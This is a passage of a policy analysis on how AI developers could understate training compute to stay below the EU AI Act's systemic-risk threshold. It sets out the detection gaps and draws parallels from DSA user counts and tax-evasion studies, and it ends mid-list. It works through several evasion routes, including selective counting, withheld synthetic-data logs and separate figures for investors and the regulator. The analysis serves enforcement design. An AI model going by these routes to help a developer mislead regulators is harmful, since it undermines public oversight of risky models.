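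By the earlier penalty calculation, the smaller company should notify only if it thinks the chance of being fined is above 20%. That chance should be far lower for a developer with good records. Notifying as a precaution is more valuable if the company's records are sloppy, or if it has a good case for contesting the classification and so might avoid some of the cost of the duties.

A cautious developer doesn't need to report a false number. If it believes it used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP but reports 1.05 × 10^25, it has misreported, even though the error favours the regulator. It has also weakened any rebuttal it might make, because a lower figure would help its case. It would do better to show the AI Office its real estimate, with the range of uncertainty, and ask what to do.

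A developer far above the threshold loses almost nothing by reporting a high figure. The EU imposes the same four duties at 5 × 10^26 FLOP as at 6 × 10^26. Such a developer might include failed experiments or public synthetic data to avoid sorting them out, or to avoid being accused of leaving something out. The Commission would then get an inflated figure even though the developer didn't intend to deceive it.

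A high figure can even help customers that modify the model, because they take on the full duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's stated training compute. If the original developer puts its total at 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.0 × 10^25, that limit rises from 1.0 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25. Few customers come near the limit, so this is a minor motive.

### What securities law does to a boast

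American securities law prohibits materially false statements to investors, by private start-ups raising money as well as by listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law, calls exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing". In March 2024 it settled its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in AI that picked investments.

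A year later the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed users' purchases. According to the charges, contractors abroad did most of the work by hand. Saniger faced possible prison, a far greater threat than the AI Act's fines on companies.

These cases concerned whether the AI did what its sellers claimed. A false compute figure would be a harder case, because the SEC would have to show that investors cared about it. They might well care if a start-up had sold itself on scale. The SEC would also need a statement definite enough to be false. "3.8 × 10^25 FLOP" would qualify, but "an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously" could mean several things. The law may therefore encourage vaguer claims as well as more honest ones.

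In January 2026, Musk announced that xAI's new data centre, Colossus 2, had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested it had only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that its computing equipment could draw 239 megawatts that month, 490 in April and 946 in June, which would make Musk's announcement about five months early.

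SpaceX was more careful in the prospectus it filed in June. It claimed 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March for Colossus and Colossus 2 together, defined as the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each can draw, and warned that this "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization". Outside estimates total about 790 megawatts, with about 300 for the first site from SemiAnalysis and 490 for the second from Epoch AI. The measures differ, so the gap doesn't show that the filing was wrong. A company is liable for material errors in a prospectus even if they are unintentional, which probably explains the care.

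SpaceX also made a claim about its low construction costs less precise. An earlier draft of its IPO filing put the cost of building the first Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The June version describes the cost only as "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". The reason for the change isn't public.

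Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October, measures compute in dollars. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's future commitments at roughly $800 billion. These sums pay for serving customers as well as for training, so readers can't work out from them how much compute any one model took. Auditors can check dollars against invoices, and investors care more about dollars than about FLOP.

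### One figure for investors, another for the regulator

No AI developer is publicly known to have given investors one training compute figure and a regulator another. A developer could do so without lying, because the two audiences ask different questions. The invented model from earlier counted as 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP under the EU's rules. Suppose its developer also spent 3 × 10^24 FLOP on failed experiments and 6.5 × 10^24 on a parent model that it used for distillation. It could truthfully tell investors that the whole project took 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If it then published its synthetic data, its EU total would fall to 9.6 × 10^24, and it would not have to notify the regulator. The investor figure would be about twice the EU figure, and both would be correct, provided that the developer told investors what it had counted.

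The developer is in trouble if it tells investors that the model itself took 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP by the EU's count but never notified the AI Office. If it tells the AI Office that it exaggerated, investors and the SEC could use that admission against it. If investors sue and it insists that the figure was true, it admits that it broke the AI Act.

The developer faces this dilemma only if someone sees both figures. Listed companies publish their prospectuses, but the two from 2026 give figures mainly in dollars and gigawatts, and both companies are far above the EU threshold. Start-ups near 10^25 raise money privately, using presentations shown to a few investors under confidentiality agreements. The AI Office would normally see such a presentation only if it asked for it or someone leaked it.

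## How a false figure would come to light today

A false compute figure would most likely come to light through a leak or a request for information from the AI Office. Outside estimates can help the office decide whom to ask, but they miss small falsehoods.

Suppose three developers each record 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for a new model, just below the EU threshold. The true totals are 1.15 × 10^25, 2.9 × 10^25 and 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the recorded figures are too low by factors of 1.2, 3 and 50. None of the developers notifies the European Commission. The table shows which checks would probably expose them if nobody had records from a cloud provider.

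| Check | Too low by a factor of 1.2 | Too low by a factor of 3 | Too low by a factor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside estimate from published details of the training | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Outside estimate from benchmark scores | No | No | Probably |
| AI Office tests the model and examines its weights | No | Perhaps | Probably |
| AI Office demands the training records | Perhaps | Probably | Yes |
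| An employee comes forward with documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI and other outsiders use the same two formulas as developers, but must find the inputs in announcements, interviews and news reports. Suppose a developer says only that it trained a model on "about 10,000" H100s for "about a month". At 40% utilisation, that gives 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer really used 8,000 chips for 20 days at 25%, the total was 3.4 × 10^24. If it used 12,000 chips for 40 days at 50%, the total was 2.1 × 10^25, and training in 8-bit could have raised it further. The highest of these figures is six times the lowest, and the EU threshold lies between them.

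When a developer discloses neither its hardware nor the size of its model, outsiders can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know better. This method is less reliable because distillation and reasoning training distort the comparison.

Epoch AI sorts its estimates by confidence. It gives a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of about 3 of its most confident estimates, and within a factor of about 30 of its speculative ones. The table applies these ranges to the three models, assuming each central estimate is exactly right.

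| True total | Range of a confident estimate | Range of a speculative estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^23 to 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^24 to 8.7 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^23 to 8.7 × 10^26 |
| 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^28 |

The recorded figure of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP is well within both ranges for the smallest model. For the middle model, it is at the very edge of the confident range, so it would look plausible if the central estimate were slightly too low. For the largest model, it falls outside even the speculative range. But the true value should fall outside the range for one estimate in ten, so an outside estimate can justify questioning a developer but can't prove that the developer lied.

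Epoch AI has published few estimates for closed models released in 2026, and their developers rarely disclose parameter counts or training times. Outsiders who have only benchmark scores will probably not notice a figure that is too low by a factor of 3. A developer can therefore lawfully weaken this check by disclosing less.

Outsiders also focus mostly on the leading models, whose developers have little reason to understate their compute. The less prominent models missing from Epoch AI's database include many of those near 10^25 FLOP, where developers have more reason to understate it.

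Electricity use, which data centres already meter, is another possible clue. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates it as usable today for detecting large amounts of computing, but warns that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often this method gives false alarms.

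Power readings would do little to expose a false figure near the threshold. The hypothetical model described earlier was pre-trained for 27 days on 30 trillion tokens. If its developer claimed to have stopped at 26 trillion, the readings would show less than four days of unexplained activity. The developer could attribute that activity to failed experiments, which the EU doesn't count.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

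An outside estimate matters legally only if it leads the AI Office to act. The AI Act's scientific panel can bring an estimate to the office's attention through a "qualified alert" under Article 90, which it can send when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk classification. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer when the panel needs it for its work.

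The panel has no compute records of its own, so an alert about a model's compute can be only as precise as the public evidence. A figure that was too low by a factor of 50 might prompt an alert because it would look suspicious for a strong model, but the panel would not notice a figure that was too low by a factor of 1.2.

### Employees who know the figure

An employee with documents could expose any of the three developers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool that lets people who work with AI developers report possible violations to the AI Office. The office promises to keep the information confidential. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel, but they will rarely know how much compute was used to train the model.

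Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. That may be of little use to an engineer employed in California or China.

California's SB 53 has its own, fairly narrow whistleblower protection. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. An engineer who runs the training cluster knows the chip-hours but may not have such a job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting lawbreaking to the authorities.

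Whistleblower protection doesn't mean that anyone will come forward. An employee might risk a career to report a model they believe is dangerous, but would probably be less likely to do so because the compute for synthetic data is missing from a total that is 15% over the threshold. The employee would also have to know the EU's counting rules well enough to rule out an honest disagreement. But if the figure were too low by a factor of 3, the engineers would know that the run had used far more tokens or chips than documented, and favourable counting could hardly explain the difference.

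### What the AI Office can demand

Until August 2026, the AI Office largely depended on developers' goodwill. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) cited an official as saying that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information. No other regulator could step in, because the AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

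According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can now demand a developer's technical documentation, which normally records the compute used, and any other information needed to assess compliance. That should cover training logs, invoices for chips and earlier drafts of the compute calculation.

If a developer has so far only failed to notify, a request also forces it to either admit the true figure or put a false one in writing. The Commission can fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and Article 91 makes the developer fully responsible for answers its lawyers send on its behalf.

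If the AI Office asks only for the total, all three developers can reply with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Records are much harder to fake. A developer whose figure is too low by a factor of 3 would need logs, invoices and saved copies of the half-trained model that all fit a run about a third of the true size. If the figure were too low by a factor of 50, almost nothing in the genuine records would fit it.

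Small understatements are harder to find, even in genuine records. Pre-training the invented model took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and only post-training and synthetic data pushed the total over the threshold. Its developer could hand over complete pre-training logs but omit those for the synthetic data, which it may have generated months earlier on other chips. This incomplete answer would be punishable, but the AI Office would first have to notice the omission.

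### The first requests

The AI Office used this power for the first time in August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Mondaq applies that number only to companies asked about copyright and training data, but the Commission's spokesman, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, gave it as the total number of companies that received requests.

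The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, how they monitor models after release, and what access they give outside evaluators. The Commission also asked how developers had followed up the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. In the other requests, it asked about copyright compliance and asked for summaries of training data. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies, as Arab 48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

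None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about the duties that come with the classification. The AI Office must therefore have had some idea of which models were above the threshold before it sent the requests. If it relied on notifications, a developer that had hidden its model would not have received the additional questions.

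A careless developer might still be caught because of how recipients are chosen. According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. A developer hiding its compute would be less likely to receive a request if the rest of its paperwork were in order.

The requests most likely went out on 24 August, the date given by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 August.

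There is also some confusion about whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and the spokesman used similar words. Mondaq explains that, under the Act's rules for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it gives an incorrect or misleading reply. It has to answer only if the Commission makes the request by formal decision.

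That distinction doesn't apply to developers of general-purpose models. Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, under which the developer "shall supply the information requested". Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine developers for failing to comply with a request or for answering it badly. Companies therefore had to answer the letters, which were "simple" in the sense that they weren't formal decisions and contained no accusation of a breach.

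### Testing the model itself

If a developer's answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also evaluate models already classified as posing systemic risk to investigate those risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations.

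*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand that evaluators get every level of access the developer's own employees have, and it mentions the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did.

The weights would reveal the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. A model with 50 billion active parameters takes up the same disk space whether it was trained on 10 trillion tokens or 30 trillion. Source code might contain the planned number of tokens, if the developer had kept the right version. The machines that host a finished model may not be the ones that trained it, so they may have no training logs.

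Test results are a better guide to what a model can do than to how much compute was used to train it. If a model performs far better than its reported compute would suggest, the developer may have lied, or it may have distilled the model from a larger one. The AI Office might not need to determine which, because it could designate the model based on its capabilities.

The Act does not clearly give the AI Office the right to enter a data centre and look for training records. Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises and interview people only for certain AI systems, including those that a developer builds on its own model. Inspecting a chatbot might turn up evidence about how its model was trained, but a developer that sells only the model would not face such an inspection.

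### Time and staff

A developer that hides its compute has to keep the secret for a long time. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach the five years begin only when the breach ends. Failing to notify would presumably count as a continuing breach for as long as the developer stayed silent. A false answer to a request is a single act, so the five years would start on the day the developer gave it. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years.

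Even occasional checks deter more over a long period. Suppose that each year the AI Office demanded full records from one in ten of the developers just below the threshold, and exposed and fined half of the developers it checked that had given false figures. A dishonest developer would have a 5% chance of a fine in any one year but about a 23% chance over five years. The smaller company in the earlier example broke even at 20%, so understating would no longer be profitable.

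The AI Office would need staff for such checks. Before its enforcement powers began, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At that size, the unit would have roughly one person for every two models that Kumar and Manning forecast will be above the threshold at the end of 2026. The unit also has other work, such as following up the summer's hacking incidents.

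Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain considered the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Compute checks alone would need far fewer people, because only a handful of new models a year are likely to be close to the threshold. The larger problem is finding out which developers to check.

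### Reliance on the developer's own records

Ansari's paper, published in April 2026, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical means of checking that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant training run. The comparison is a little uneven, since Biden's executive order had ended more than a year earlier and the UK tests models by voluntary agreement, without a compute threshold. The finding fits the EU well, however, and it still holds under the enforcement powers that began in August, because the additional records the AI Office can now demand also come from the developer.

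Chips could in principle provide better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track the operations it performs, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat because they were designed to find faults and can be accessed through the chip's firmware. Tamper-resistant meters would be more reliable, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work had begun when the paper appeared, regulators could have expected to start relying on these meters between late 2031 and 2034.

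## What firms do when other laws let them report their own size

Nobody has published data on how accurate AI developers' compute records are. But companies have long reported their own users, revenue and pollution to regulators, and courts and researchers have sometimes compared those reports with a second figure. Their findings help explain how companies misreport when they have the chance and what discourages them, though they can't prove anything about AI developers.

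### Platforms that count their own users

The closest parallel is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines and is separate from the Digital Markets Act, under which ByteDance contested its status. A service with at least 45 million "average monthly active recipients" in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can become a "very large" platform or search engine. It must then assess and reduce the risks it poses to society and pay a fee towards its supervision. Breaking the DSA can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to CNA's *Stripchat loses legal fight against EU tech label*.

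Each company counts its own users. *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* (Garot, 2026) explains that a recipient is anyone who sees information on the platform, even without an account or a purchase. Companies should avoid counting the same person twice and should leave out bots where possible. They may also leave out accidental visits. The European Commission can prescribe a counting method but has only issued guidance, so companies have chosen their own methods.

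The DSA differs from the AI Act in two ways that affect the incentive to undercount. Every platform except those run by small companies has to publish its user count every six months, even if it is below the threshold, while an AI developer below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to report its compute to the Commission. A platform's extra duties also begin only after the Commission designates it, so it can delay them by undercounting. An AI developer's extra duties begin when its model crosses the threshold, even if no one has noticed.

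The table shows six services for which the count was important. The figures are in millions of monthly users in the EU.

| Service | Company's figure | Commission's figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 32 (six months to January 2024) | "Above 45" | Designated December 2023; court case pending in July 2026 |
| Stripchat | 31.8 (February 2023) | 62 | Designated December 2023; designation ended May 2025; lost in court October 2026 |
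| Telegram | 41 (six months to February 2024) | None published | Not on the Commission's list in July 2026 |
| Zalando | About 30 | More than 83 | Designated April 2023; lost in court September 2025 and appealed |
| WhatsApp's channels | 46.8 (second half of 2024) | None published | Designated January 2026 |
| ChatGPT search | 41.3 (six months to March 2025), then 120.4 (six months to September 2025) | None published | Designated August 2026 |

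### Stripchat and Pornhub

Stripchat, a site for live sex shows, is the best-documented case. Its owner, Technius, used data from Similarweb, which estimates how many people visit websites. According to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), Technius first removed people who had visited on several devices, then subtracted another 49% for "bounces", visitors who left after seeing one page. Subtracting 49% from the Commission's 62 million gives 31.6 million, almost exactly what Technius reported.

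The Commission used the same Similarweb data but rejected the 49% deduction, because Similarweb's count of unique visitors already left out many bounces. On 14 October 2026, the EU's General Court agreed with the Commission. According to Adnkronos' *Stripchat è piattaforma molto grande*, the court found that Technius had "artificially" reduced its count.

The Commission's figure seems to have been wrong too. A revised calculation in 2024 put Stripchat's audience for the same period at 37.3 million, below the threshold. Legal 500 attributes the revision to Technius, but ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026) attributes it to Similarweb. If the new number is right, Technius had reported 15% too few users and the Commission had counted 66% too many. The court upheld the designation anyway because it judged the decision on the information the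 Commission had at the time.

A developer could make a similar deduction from its compute, for example by leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic samples it later discarded, which counts under the guidelines. The Commission could correct this if it had the developer's full calculation, as it did with Stripchat's bounces. For Stripchat, though, the Commission could also get an audience estimate from a company that measures thousands of websites. No company measures AI developers' compute in this way, so the AI Office would need the developer's own inputs.

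Pornhub's owner, Aylo, is still fighting its designation. Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU’s DSA* reports that the Commission considered Pornhub's first figure unreliable and turned to Similarweb. Aylo answered that it had given the Commission extensive data and explained its method, according to Brussels Signal's *Pornhub puts up stiff opposition to EC over size measurement* (2024). It went to court on 1 March 2024, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Aylo Freesites v Commission* (2024), and Garot listed the case as pending in July 2026. The European Commission's public list of designated services gives Pornhub's figure only as "above 45", so outsiders can't judge whose figure is more accurate, and the Stripchat revision is a reason not to assume that it is the Commission's.

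Early in 2025, the four largest porn sites all reported far fewer users than before. heise online's *Digital Services Act* gives 26.6 million users for Pornhub, just under 20 million for Stripchat, and a fall from 77 million to 46 million for XNXX. XNXX's 40% fall in half a year looks more like a new way of counting than a loss of users, though some people may have left these sites. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that experts saw the figures as a sign that platforms had a fair amount of freedom in how they counted. The Commission ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025, but Pornhub, XVideos and XNXX were still designated in July 2026.

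### Telegram

The messaging app Telegram reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). Its next figure was due in August, but the company said only that it was well below the threshold. The European Conservative's *Telegram Facing Greater Scrutiny from Brussels* reports that a Commission spokesman asked for "a precise figure".

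The Commission's Joint Research Centre began making its own estimate of Telegram's EU users, according to Mezha.Media's *EU is checking whether Telegram concealed the number of its European users* (2024). BNN Bloomberg's *EU builds case to place Telegram under stricter content scrutiny* (2024) cited Similarweb data showing 50.7 million monthly users of Telegram's Android app in just seven EU countries. But the DSA's count excludes people who only use private messaging, and Similarweb's figure didn't separate them from people who used the public channels.

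The Commission told the European Parliament in 2024 that it was watching platforms whose user numbers were growing, and that Belgium's regulator supervised Telegram. Nearly two years after the missed figure, Telegram was still not on the list. Its public channels may have had fewer than 45 million users, so this doesn't show that Telegram hid any.

Outside evidence about compute has the same weakness. A record of all the computation a developer's chips performed could show far more than 10^25 FLOP without showing that any one model had crossed the threshold. The AI Office is in a better position in one respect, because it doesn't share responsibility with a national regulator and can fine a developer for an incomplete answer.

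### Zalando and the question of whom to count

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, openly disagreed with the Commission about which users to count. It sells its own goods and also lets other companies sell through its site. The DSA covers only the second activity, because it defines a platform as a service that hosts information from others. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million counted, which it estimated from the value of the other companies' sales.

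The General Court rejected Zalando's challenge to its platform's designation in case T-348/23. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation of its eponymous platform* (2025), some products had a single page regardless of who sold them, and shoppers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size. Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen information from other sellers, so the Commission could treat all 83 million visitors as if they had.

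Garot adds that the court knew its broad definition might lead some platforms to count too many users. The court saw no harm in that, because the figure only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. Counting too few users would undermine the law. Zalando has appealed.

Zalando's figure and the Commission's differed by a factor of 2.8, although both sides had the same facts. The Commission's guidelines on compute leave less room for such disputes, because they list what counts and require an estimate accurate to within 30%. But developers also do work that is hard to divide between models. If a developer generates synthetic data for three models and keeps no record of which model used which part, a court that followed the Zalando judgment might let the Commission assign all of that compute to each model. The developer could reply that the guidelines allow estimates in a way the DSA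 does not, but keeping separate records from the start would be safer.

Developers are also unlikely to avoid obligations by arguing that the counting rules aren't binding. In the Stripchat case, the General Court held that the lack of an official method for counting users didn't make the law too uncertain. The same court did annul Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees because the Commission had used a common counting method without first adopting it in a delegated act. But those fees, unlike the designations, depend on the exact number of users, and the AI Act doesn't charge developers per FLOP.

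### ChatGPT search, WhatsApp and AliExpress

OpenAI has published user numbers for ChatGPT's search feature since 2024. Search Engine Land reported growth from 11.2 million to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, leaving the feature 8% below the threshold. Six months later OpenAI reported 120.4 million (Euronews, 2025), and its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. Without the later figures, someone might have suspected OpenAI of choosing a counting method that kept it below the threshold.

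A single figure just below a threshold is therefore poor evidence of misreporting, because any growing service has to pass through that range. The same is true of an AI developer whose first large model used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. However, a developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas OpenAI could hardly stop more Europeans from using its search feature when it had 44 million users there.

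OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's search feature, and says the figure doesn't cover ChatGPT as a whole. It gained time without misreporting anything, even though this narrower count was far above the threshold when OpenAI published it in October 2025. The following April, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the service. The Commission designated it on 31 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

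Other companies have also reported figures that worked against them. WhatsApp reported 46.8 million users, only 4% over the threshold, and a slightly stricter definition of a user would probably have brought it below. *DSA MAU Second Disclosure Aug2023* (husovec.eu, 2023) preserves an August 2023 statement in which AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, reported 135.9 million. AliExpress added that the number would be below 45 million if it counted only people who had logged in, which would have been a defensible count because only those people can buy anything.

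These cases can't show how common undercounting is. They became known because the Commission or a journalist took an interest, and only a few dozen platforms are this large. Measuring how often companies misreport requires data on thousands of companies.

### Bunching among Spanish firms

With enough companies, researchers can detect misreporting near a threshold without knowing any company's true figure. They make a histogram of the reported figures. If companies have no reason to care about the threshold, the number of companies should change smoothly across it. If some adjust their figures to stay below the threshold, there will be too many companies just under it and too few just above, a pattern economists call bunching.

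To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the parts of the histogram well away from the threshold and use the curve to predict how many companies should be near it. The excess is:

B = Σ (observed number − predicted number), over the bars just below the threshold

Suppose each bar covers €100,000 of revenue and the curve predicts 200 firms per bar. If the three bars below the threshold contain 220, 250 and 280 firms, the excess is 150. The curve predicts that many firms in the first €75,000 above the threshold, so the excess is as large as if all of them had moved below it. In practice, some firms move from much further above the threshold, and some just above it stay.

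*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) applied this method to Spanish firms' accounts from 1999 to 2007 and found clear bunching just below €6 million in reported revenue. A special unit of Spain's tax authority oversees firms above that line. It has more staff per firm and better-trained auditors, so these firms face closer checks. The tax rate generally doesn't change at €6 million, so a firm that wants to stay below is mostly trying to avoid attention.

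A bunching firm might have hidden some sales, or it might really have sold less. The study examined the firms' costs to find out which was more likely. Suppose an invented firm has €6.4 million in sales and spends half of that on materials and a fifth on wages. The table shows what its accounts would look like if it reported €5.9 million.

| What the firm does | Materials as a share of reported sales | Wages as a share of reported sales |
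|---|---|---|
| Reports €6.4 million truthfully | 50% | 20% |
| Really shrinks to €5.9 million | About 50% | About 20% |
| Hides €0.5 million of sales | 54% | 22% |
| Hides the sales and also pays some staff off the books | 54% | Below 20% |

Spanish firms that reported sales just below €6 million spent unusually large amounts on materials relative to those sales, but unusually little on wages. A firm that had produced less should have cut both in rough proportion, so Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez concluded that the bunching came largely from false reporting. This evidence is indirect, since firms with unusual cost structures might be the ones most anxious to avoid the tax unit, but it is much stronger than the histogram alone.

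They also found more bunching in industries that sell mainly to other businesses. Buyers in those industries keep records of their purchases, which well-staffed auditors can compare with the seller's accounts. A shop that sells to the public leaves fewer such records, so it has less reason to avoid closer supervision.

The Spanish study supports the idea that companies will adjust a reported figure just to avoid closer supervision, which is much of what crossing the EU's compute threshold brings. It is weak evidence of how many AI developers would do so, because a family firm needs only one accountant's help to leave a few invoices out of its books, while a developer that trims 10% from its compute total needs several engineers to stay silent. The developer may, however, be able to get the same reduction by choosing a favourable counting method.

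### Danish taxpayers and a second report

If companies misreport figures that only they know, a second report from someone else should help. The best evidence for this comes from personal income tax. In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds tell the tax authority what they paid each person. People themselves report other income, such as earnings from self-employment.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The audits found that people had failed to declare well under 1% of the income that a third party also reported, but about 40% of the income that no third party reported. Overall evasion was low because third parties report most Danish income.

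The two kinds of income differ in other ways, and self-employed people may be more willing to cheat. But having any income that nobody else reported predicted evasion much better than a person's age, sex and other characteristics did. Auditors miss some hidden income, so the true gap may be larger.

The following year, the tax authority sent randomly chosen people a letter warning that it might audit them. Both the letters and the previous year's audits made people declare more of the income they reported themselves. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct.

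Training compute is more like income that no third party reports, because nobody else routinely sends the AI Office a figure. But the 40% figure for hidden income can't be applied to compute, because a training run involves staff, chips and large bills, while a self-employed plumber can take cash that nobody else sees. The finding that warning letters worked is more useful, because the AI Office could send similar letters, at almost no cost, to developers that it thinks might be near the threshold.

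A Danish payslip is also an unusually good check on a tax return, because it states the same amount under the same definition and the employer usually gains nothing by changing it. A developer's compute total follows the EU's own rules on synthetic data and experiments, so another company's records would rarely contain the same number.

Kleven and colleagues also studied people whose income was near a point where the tax rate jumps. People bunched below these points mostly by lawful means, such as shifting income into a pension, rather than by evasion. AI developers can also stay below a threshold lawfully, by stopping training a little earlier.

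### Ecuadorian firms that corrected only half the sum

A second report may cover only part of the calculation. Ecuador's tax authority compared firms' declared revenue with records from their customers and other sources, then asked firms that had declared less than the records showed to correct their tax returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied how these firms responded.

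Firms that corrected their returns did declare more revenue. They also raised their costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. Companies pay tax on profit, so the authority collected very little. An invented firm shows the effect, with a tax rate of 25%:

| | Original return | Corrected revenue only | Corrected revenue and higher costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
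| Costs | $900,000 | $900,000 | $1,092,000 |
| Profit | $100,000 | $300,000 | $108,000 |
| Tax | $25,000 | $75,000 | $27,000 |

Some of the extra costs may have been real, since a firm that hides sales may also hide the purchases behind them. But firms had good reason to declare those costs the first time, so it is suspicious that they declared them just when they offset the new revenue.

The EU's compute rules would let a developer do something similar. Suppose it reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to the AI Office, and an outside record shows that its chips performed 1.3 × 10^25. The developer could accept the higher number but keep its reported total for the model by saying that 3.4 × 10^24 went on failed experiments, which don't count. The AI Office would then have to check the exclusions as well as the total, and an outside record can't confirm the exclusions.

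This would be harder for a developer than for an Ecuadorian firm, which can invent a vague administrative expense. Experiments leave logs, saved models and emails, and 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP is about a third of a large training run.

When the tax authority's letter named the amount of revenue it had found, Ecuadorian firms also tended to declare exactly that amount, without volunteering any revenue the authority had missed. The AI Office should therefore ask a developer for its full calculation before revealing what it already knows. A developer will find it harder to falsify the calculation if it doesn't know which number it has to match.

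### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Regulators often rely on a private auditor instead of a second record. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the work.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the experiment changed several things at once:

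- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
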